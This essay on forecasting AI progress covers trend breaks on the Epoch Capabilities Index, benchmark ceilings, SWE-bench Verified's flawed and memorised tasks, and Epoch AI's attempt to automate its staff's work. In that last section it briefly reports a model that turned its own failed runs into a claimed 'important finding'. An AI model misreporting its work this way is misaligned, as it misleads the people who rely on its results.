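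A jump of that size is also hard to imagine on the index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so even a ten-year jump would be 140 points, about three times the distance from GPT-4 to the best model of November 2026. Much smaller breaks, equal to only a few months of progress, can make a forecast for next year wrong.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the causes of the largest clear jumps. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't take the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.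 If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

Grace thinks forecasters could have predicted a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has to fly thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean at all, and rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone who plotted only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have missed these signs.

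### The jumps of 2024 to 2026

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2%. It also reported that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The best general-purpose model in September had scored 18%, but programs written specially for these puzzles had already passed 50%. A forecaster who tracked the best score by any system would therefore have seen a much smaller jump than one who tracked only general-purpose models.

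OpenAI had given a hint of the jump on ARC-AGI in September, when it showed that its first reasoning model, o1, did better the longer it thought. But longer thinking can explain only a little of that jump. Doubling o3's computing power 7.4 times raised its score by 0.81 in log-odds, or 0.11 per doubling. At that rate, going from 18% to 75.7% would take 24 doublings, or more than ten million times as much thinking. Most of the gain must have come from changes in training, which outsiders could not see.

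On the Epoch index, o3 hardly stands out. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 147.1, about five weeks ahead of the trend line through reasoning models, which stood at 145.7. FrontierMath scores then jumped again. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% on the same tiers for a model released in June 2026. Epoch AI had revised at least part of the test, so the comparison is rough. Over those six months the index rose at 15 points a year, almost exactly its usual pace. FrontierMath scores jumped because models had reached the steep middle of the test's S-shaped curve.

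A larger break seemed to come on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal tests. A blog post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rise from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At 14 points a year, this is

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months of progress

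so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the line. The "eight months" in the title come from Anthropic's estimate that progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, a slope that depends almost entirely on one model.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret. Outsiders had only a rough idea of the inputs. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic trained the model with about 10^27 calculations, but that is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict. The post's author, who had recently written about the future pace of development, "completely failed to anticipate this". Public information was enough to expect a stronger model that spring, but not one five months early.

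For the field as a whole, the jump was much smaller. Epoch AI's trend line for the best model from any company was at 159.5 that day, with a 90% range of about 157 to 164. Epoch AI rates Opus 4.6 about two points higher than Anthropic does, so Mythos Preview would score about 163 on Epoch AI's scale, inside the range. Sixteen days later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the company's earlier trend line.

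The post also considers a scenario in which time horizons now double every month, which would let models handle tasks of more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The author sensibly thought this unlikely and Mythos Preview probably an outlier. At Anthropic's steepest estimate of the slope, 67 points a year, the index would have reached about 200 by November.

The actual record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to the records up to June, had reached 167.9 by then. The new record was six points higher, or five months of progress, and at the top of the 90% range.

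Part of that gap probably comes from Epoch AI re-estimating the index's scores as new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives 169 and 166. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar rise of two or three points, the model was only about three months ahead of the line.

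Fable 5.2 came with more warning than Mythos Preview, because METR published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress four days before the release. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The growth in the public record is close to this lower figure. The record rose 21 points in the year to November 2026, which is 1.5 times the usual pace, or between 1.3 and 1.4 times after subtracting the two or three points. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index, so a second company has also reached this level.

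### Why a change of slope matters more

A change of slope, unlike a jump, moves distant dates more than near ones. If a milestone is four years away on the current line, a jump worth five months brings it to 3.6 years away. If progress instead becomes 2.3 times as fast, as it did on the index when reasoning models arrived, the milestone is 1.7 years away. Extending the old line of about six points a year from September 2024 would have given a forecast record of about 146 in November 2026, 28 points too low.

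In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions against later scores, then added a data point and repeated. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

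Within a few months, companies had started using more reinforcement learning, and models were using more computing power on each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers and so provide feedback for training. In late 2024, this was a good reason to expect faster progress on such tests, and to be less sure about tests that need a human marker.

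A forecaster relying on the scores alone would have been slow to detect the acceleration. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the release of the first reasoning model, which is the likely cause. Analysts with two more years of data couldn't match the acceleration to that cause, so a forecaster at the time had little hope of dating it.

Grace found that jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to happen together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

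### When progress stalls

Image recognition had nearly stopped improving just before deep learning took over. In ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the best program that used the older methods had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before. But AlexNet, a deep neural network, entered the same contest and got 15.3%. By AI Impacts' method, the jump was

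(25.8 − 15.3) / 2.4 − 1 = 3.4 years

Scores on PASCAL VOC, another standard test, which measures how well programs find objects in photographs, had also hardly improved for a few years. In 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley used a network like AlexNet to raise the best score by more than 30% in relative terms. Forecasters who looked only at these two series would have predicted continued slow progress. As with rockets, the warning came from a neighbouring field, speech recognition, where neural networks had cut errors by up to a third in 2011.

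Driverless cars took much longer to recover. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers in 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. In 2022 Ford gave up on the driverless company it had backed. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each.

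All these people had a product to promote, but trend extrapolation would have struggled too. California makes companies report how often a test driver has to take over. Google's cars drove about 1,240 miles per takeover in the first report, 5,130 in 2016 and 5,600 in 2017. At the growth rate between the first two figures, the cars would reach 100,000 miles per takeover about two years after the 2016 report. At the rate between the last two, they would take 33 years from the 2017 report. Growth later returned, and Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025.

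### Why trends depend on their inputs

Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Capability has risen steadily while computing power, data, money and the number of researchers have all grown quickly. If these inputs stop growing, progress should slow even if they stay high, so a forecaster should plot them next to the scores and ask how long each can keep growing.

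Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a formula. In their model, a time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and good ideas may get harder to find. If the computing power for experiments grows steadily, algorithms end up improving at a rate proportional to that growth. Both sources of progress then depend on the same input, which gives

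growth rate of horizons = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's past figures. If the growth rate of computing power halves, horizons take twice as long to double.

Suppose horizons double every seven months, and the growth rate of computing power halves 21 months from now:

| Doublings needed | Months on the old trend | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
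|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| 6 | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| 8 | 56 | 91 | 35 |

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, reaches one month seven years later than on that trend.

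To test the model, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with computing power in a nearly straight line, as the model predicts, but flattened slightly at the top. The researchers do not consider this decisive.

Progress since then has been faster than the formula implied. OpenAI projected that computing power would grow at about the old rate until 2028, so horizons should have kept doubling every seven months, but by November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The most likely reason is that companies had found better uses for computing power in reinforcement learning and long thinking, which would raise c. At the new pace, some milestones would also arrive before a slowdown in 2028 could delay them. Going from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 to a one-month horizon takes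 3.8 doublings, or 14 months.

### Limits on growth, and AI that speeds up research

No company can triple its spending every year for long. One that starts at $10 billion a year would be spending $2.4 trillion a year after five years. Electricity sets a similar limit. If the largest data centre used one gigawatt and that figure doubled every year, it would reach 256 gigawatts after eight years, more than half of what the United States now uses on average. More efficient chips postpone these limits, but a forecaster can still predict them years ahead.

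Shortages can slow growth sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. He thinks this could not last because there was not enough computing power.

AI that helps with research can cause the opposite error. The computing-power formula leaves out this help because it treats experiments as the only limit on finding better algorithms. In an informal survey described in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, 130 of Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity, averaging about fourfold. Overall progress speeds up by less because researchers still have to wait for experiments.

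Progress speeds up by less than researchers' output grows, but how much less is in dispute. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power. Anthropic thought that doubling the speed would take a roughly fortyfold gain in output, about ten times the gain it saw. That implies a power of 0.19, so a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies a power of 0.40.

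METR's later figures are closer to Greenblatt's. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. These figures don't settle the dispute, because by then Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos Preview. Outsiders also can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

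### What a forecaster can check beforehand

The most useful check is whether the inputs can keep growing until the date when the trend is projected to reach the milestone. Companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead, so any limit on next year's growth is usually already known. If the projected date is in the 2030s, the forecaster should work out how much spending and electricity the trend would require, and choose a later date if the totals look impossible.

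A forecaster should also look for a rival method that is still behind but improving faster, as rockets were before 1957 and neural networks were before 2012. It helps to know how much effort went into the current record. If a few people with little hardware set it, as in Go before AlphaGo, one large company can multiply that effort within a year. An increase that large is much harder where the biggest companies already compete.

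Trends that have changed shape in the past may also be more likely to jump. In AI Impacts' data, all ten trends that had looked linear at some times and exponential at others contained jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept one shape. This is a reason for forecasters to give a wider range of dates when past progress has been irregular.

After a surprising record, a forecaster can use the next few models to judge whether to change the slope of the trend. Mythos Preview was far above the trend line for Anthropic's models, but Opus 4.7 was back on it nine days later. With Fable 5.2, a second company reached about the same level within weeks, which is better evidence of a faster trend. Even then, the forecaster should recalculate the old scores on the current version of the index before changing the slope, because a three-point revision looks the same as two and a half months of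 progress.

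## Does the measure reach the milestone? Ceilings, flawed tests and unmeasured goals

A trend can continue exactly as forecast and still give the wrong date for a milestone. The scores may reach a limit, stop reflecting real ability, or measure something other than the milestone.

### Where the scale ends

SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on fixing 500 real software problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. A straight line at that rate, one point a month, would pass 100% after 19 months, so forecasters extend the log-odds instead.

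The limit is easier to overlook on a test like RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages. The best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 during 2025. If it grew by the same factor in 2026, it would reach 2.1, but AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) puts the highest possible score at around 2.0.

An S-shaped curve levels off, so it looks like the safer choice. Its usual formula is

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

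where L is the ceiling, k is the speed of progress and m is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The trouble is that the early scores hardly depend on L. Suppose a test has a best score of 2% in the first year and 4% in the second. Curves with three different ceilings then predict:

| Ceiling | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8% | 60% | 93% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 39% | 48% |
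| 25% | 7.4% | 23% | 25% |

In year 3 the predictions differ by less than half a point. On a test with 500 questions, luck typically moves a score of 8% by more than a point, so nobody could tell which curve was right. A forecaster can start to estimate the ceiling only when the yearly gains stop growing, which happens when the score reaches half the ceiling. METR avoided S-shaped curves for time horizons partly for this reason.

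Faulty questions can lower the ceiling on a percentage test below 100%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. OpenAI's reviewers later found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass any of those, the ceiling would be 83.6%.

The assumed ceiling changes how fast recent progress appears. With a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the gain is calculated using ln(p / (0.836 − p)) and comes to 1.25, about three and a half times as large.

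The flawed tasks also make two forecasts look worse than they did at the time. To reach the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025, models had to pass at least 22 of them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records that *AI 2027* had forecast 85% by the middle of that year, and to reach that score models had to pass at least seven. Models do sometimes pass flawed tasks, though, so scores can exceed the 83.6% ceiling.

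### Have chess ratings reached their ceiling?

Elo ratings have no formal maximum, but chess ratings may have a practical one. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018 that the ratings of chess programs would level off within a few years. Every position has at least one move that leads to the best possible result, and nobody can play better than a player who always finds such a move.

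Felten worked out how far below perfect play a very good program could be. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and plays 50 moves a game. It then makes one mistake every two games, so Felten took it to play half its games perfectly. Against a perfect player it would get half the points in those games and, at worst, nothing in the rest, for a total of at least 25%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is behind by

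400 × log10(0.75 / 0.25) = 191 points

so perfect play can't be more than about 200 points above this program. (Strictly, the share of perfect games is 0.99^50, or 61%, which brings the limit down to about 145 points.)

Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of around 3600. The best program on Felten's graph was rated about 3400, and AlphaZero, a newer program from DeepMind, perhaps 3500. If ratings kept rising by the usual 50 points a year, programs would reach that ceiling in two to four years, between 2020 and 2022.

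Ratings kept rising until at least 2020. AI Impacts gives the top program on the Swedish list a rating of 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. Depending on the month of the first figure, the top rating was rising by 18 to 50 points a year, which could be a sharp slowdown or none at all. The later rating is still 42 points below Regan's estimate, so it doesn't refute Felten, though it doesn't support him much either. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound.

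A comparison with 3600 also assumes both numbers are on the same scale, but the Swedish association once lowered its whole list by 100 points. A correspondence-chess master commenting on Felten's post suggested a check that doesn't use ratings. Complete databases exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer, so anyone with enough computing power could count how often a program misses the best move. This would test only endgames, but it would measure the distance from perfect play directly.

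The ceiling did not affect the milestone that most people cared about, which was programs passing Kasparov. His best rating was about 750 points below Regan's ceiling, or 15 years of progress at the usual rate, so forecasters could date that milestone by extending a straight line, without accounting for the ceiling. A 90% score on a test with faulty questions is close enough to the test's ceiling that forecasters have to account for it.

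### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. Many tasks in the original 2023 version were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Companies then used the benchmark for almost every new model.

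In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same. The company had re-examined 138 tasks that o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The 82 flawed tasks come from this group. In 49 of them, the hidden tests require details that the description leaves out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug, but the original fix repaired three, and the tests check all of them.

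The other defect was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. In a separate case, GPT-5.2 worked out an unstated requirement by recalling the release notes of the software it was repairing.

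GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On a 500-task test, that adds 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Memory need not explain the entire rise, since earlier models may also have remembered some answers, and a good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. But a six-point gain may reflect little real improvement.

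Flawed grading lowers scores, and remembered answers raise them. A trend line fitted to these scores may predict the next score quite well, because both errors are already in the data, and still be a poor guide to how quickly models are getting better at fixing software. That is acceptable if the milestone is a score of 90%, but a forecaster who wants to know when models will be able to do a programmer's job needs another test. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of remembered answers, but anyone who switches has to start a new data series.

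Scores on the same test can stop being comparable over time, even without a new version of the questions. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the tasks, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out the earlier results. A forecaster who combined the old and new scores would have seen a burst of apparent progress caused by the software upgrade.

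Problems like these seem to be common. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported the outcome of Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight tests. The reviewers approved one, called three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

A fresh version of a test can show how much models rely on memory. Epoch AI has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. To see whether Astra was relying on what it had read, Epoch also had it play the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, it won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't rule out a role for memory, but memory alone can't easily explain success in a new game. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at the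 hardest setting in the original and 95% in the sequel. The original game is therefore saturated at the basic difficulty but far from saturated at the hardest.

### The trends that people remember

People also trust trends more than they should because they mostly remember those that lasted. Suppose forecasters start with 64 trends, each with a 50% chance of breaking in any given decade. After 60 years, one is left on average. People will cite it as proof that trends hold, but it still has a 50% chance of breaking in the next decade. Some real trends are more durable than others, so a long record is some evidence that a trend will continue, but it is weaker evidence if many other trends broke and were forgotten.

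Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that held, and people who say it held usually mean the version about how much computation a dollar buys, which kept growing. MIRI points out that the version about the speed of a single processor broke down in 2004, after which chipmakers had to run many processors side by side.

AI tests can also produce the opposite bias. Companies lose interest in a test once models do well on it, so the tests in current use are the ones models still do poorly on. Anyone who looks only at those will underestimate how capable AI is. Forecasters can correct for both biases by listing the series in advance and continuing to score all of them, including those that are no longer interesting.

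### From faster computers to human-level AI

Human-level AI has never had a scale of its own, so several forecasters used computing power, which has records going back decades. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer programs that do similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gives

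1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions a second

He extended the trend in the price of computing and predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. That part came true. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that performs some 80 trillion calculations a second. (A calculation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the match is close enough for a forecast made 24 years earlier.)

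Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. MIRI reports that he also based this on hardware trends, but added in a 2003 reprint that people might have enough hardware and still not have solved the software problem. The year 2030 has not yet passed, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one else had been able to solve, so it is too early to call his forecast a failure.

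Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes a third forecast of this kind. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. His estimate is 100 times Moravec's, but that is only 6.6 doublings, which shifts the date by ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. When a trend is exponential, even a large error in the threshold shifts the date fairly little, provided that some value of the measure does correspond to the milestone.

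Software was the part that was not on the scale. Erdil lists what should be enough to build a network that can do whatever the brain does:

- about 10^15 operations a second to run it
- about 10^24 operations to train it, since a person of 30 has lived for roughly a billion seconds
- as much training data as a person takes in
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Erdil considers the first three met for most tasks, so the hardware forecasters were right about what they had measured. The algorithm is still missing, and no one knows how much searching it will take to find. Evolution found one, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10^45 operations on what that could have taken. AI developers had spent somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If the answer is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in the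 remaining range, the chance of finding it by then is

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

or 16% from the lower starting point. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. Most of the result comes from the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which is a judgement and not a trend.

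### What happens at a given height of the line?

According to MIRI, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" ultra-intelligent machines. Deep Thought reached that strength by about 1990 but could only play chess. A forecaster who extended the trend in chess ratings in 1976 could have dated the program fairly well and still been wrong by decades about how close ultra-intelligent machines were.

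Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn this into a general objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a steady line often continues for another year or two, but object that the height of the line usually isn't what people want to know. Their example is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity falls smoothly as models grow, but nobody could have said beforehand which value would go with which strength at chess, so developers had to train the model to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same applies to the point at which AI could kill everyone, and they decline to give a date for it.

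The choice of measure became a practical question in December 2026. Wissner-Gross (2026) reports in *Welcome to December 6, 2026* that OpenAI had proposed pacing the development of the strongest models by their pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Anthropic published its own curve but warned that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

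The best reply is that a rough proxy still beats a guess if people know how rough it is. Suppose past cases suggest that models will manage some task when they reach between 180 and 240 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record in November 2026 was 174, and it had been rising by 14 points a year, so the crossing date is between

(180 − 174) / 14 = 0.4 years

and

(240 − 174) / 14 = 4.7 years

away. That is a wide range, but it is far narrower than the spread of opinion on most AI milestones. Someone who forecasts by judgement doesn't know the right height either and may not notice that she has assumed one.

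This reply works only where there are past cases to learn from. Epoch AI can convert its index into expected scores on a test because dozens of models have taken both that test and others. No earlier AI could have killed everyone, so the 180 and 240 in a calculation like this one would be guesses, and the arithmetic would add nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that milestone, but their argument is much weaker against a forecast of when models will manage a slightly harder version of work they already do.

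Erdil draws nearly the same boundary. He thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at least a little, but a bad one for tasks it can't do at all. A line through several scores near zero is almost flat, so extending it may put success decades or centuries away just before a new method arrives. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that showed what AI could do at the time. The table did not include answering questions, writing programs, creating pictures or doing mathematics. A forecaster who extended every line in it would not have forecast the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

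### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Some newer tests try to get closer to the milestone by using real work. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in a wide range of jobs, using hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that models beat it soon after its release, without showing that they could take over the jobs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* attributes this to the tasks in such tests, which are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would mean that people hand over more of their work to AI, not that AI does the whole job.

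Epoch AI then tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its employees do, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help. In the October results, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a human would have had to revise or reject every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

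The models did best at coding and data analysis. In one experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs produced none, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong reports that none met the standard for an employee, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the capabilities index.

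A score of 65% does not mean that models are 65% of the way there. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model is equally likely to meet each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of producing acceptable work is then:

| Share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chances at the low end are better than this, but the pattern should be similar. Scores can climb for years while almost no work is good enough to use unchecked, and then a few more points make most of it usable. A forecaster who waits for the share of automated tasks to show a trend will get very little warning.

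The test is small and covers one unusual employer. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they go on removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate progress. They would need to keep counting the old tasks to produce a series that forecasters could extrapolate.

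### Fast tests and a median date of 2050

The expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI looks strange beside the test scores. Superforecasters in the same Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a median of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is later. For the overall chance of AGI by a given year to be 50%, the chance under the assumption must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' figures under the assumption were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about halfway between those dates, at about 2057.

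Someone can forecast such a date and still expect test scores to keep rising fast. The definition requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the word "every" accounts for much of the delay. If AI overtakes good professionals in 100 occupations at dates that follow a bell curve centred on 2035, with about two-thirds of them within six years of that date, the last of the 100 would come at around 2050. Most office work would have changed long before then. The limit on cost and the need for most of the panel to agree that AGI exists could delay the milestone further.

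On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank above that of electricity. Their medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so many of them apparently think AI could transform the world before it meets this definition.

But a demanding definition may not fully explain the panel's 2050 forecast. Before the survey closed, models had nearly passed the time horizon that the same panel forecast for the end of 2026, which suggests that its members underestimate how fast models are improving. This isn't evidence of how far test scores are from real jobs. If the experts are right about that distance but models cover it twice as fast as they assume, 24 years become 12 and the date moves from 2050 to 2038. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still couldn't do its employees' work, which is a reason not to move the date much earlier than that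 on test scores alone.
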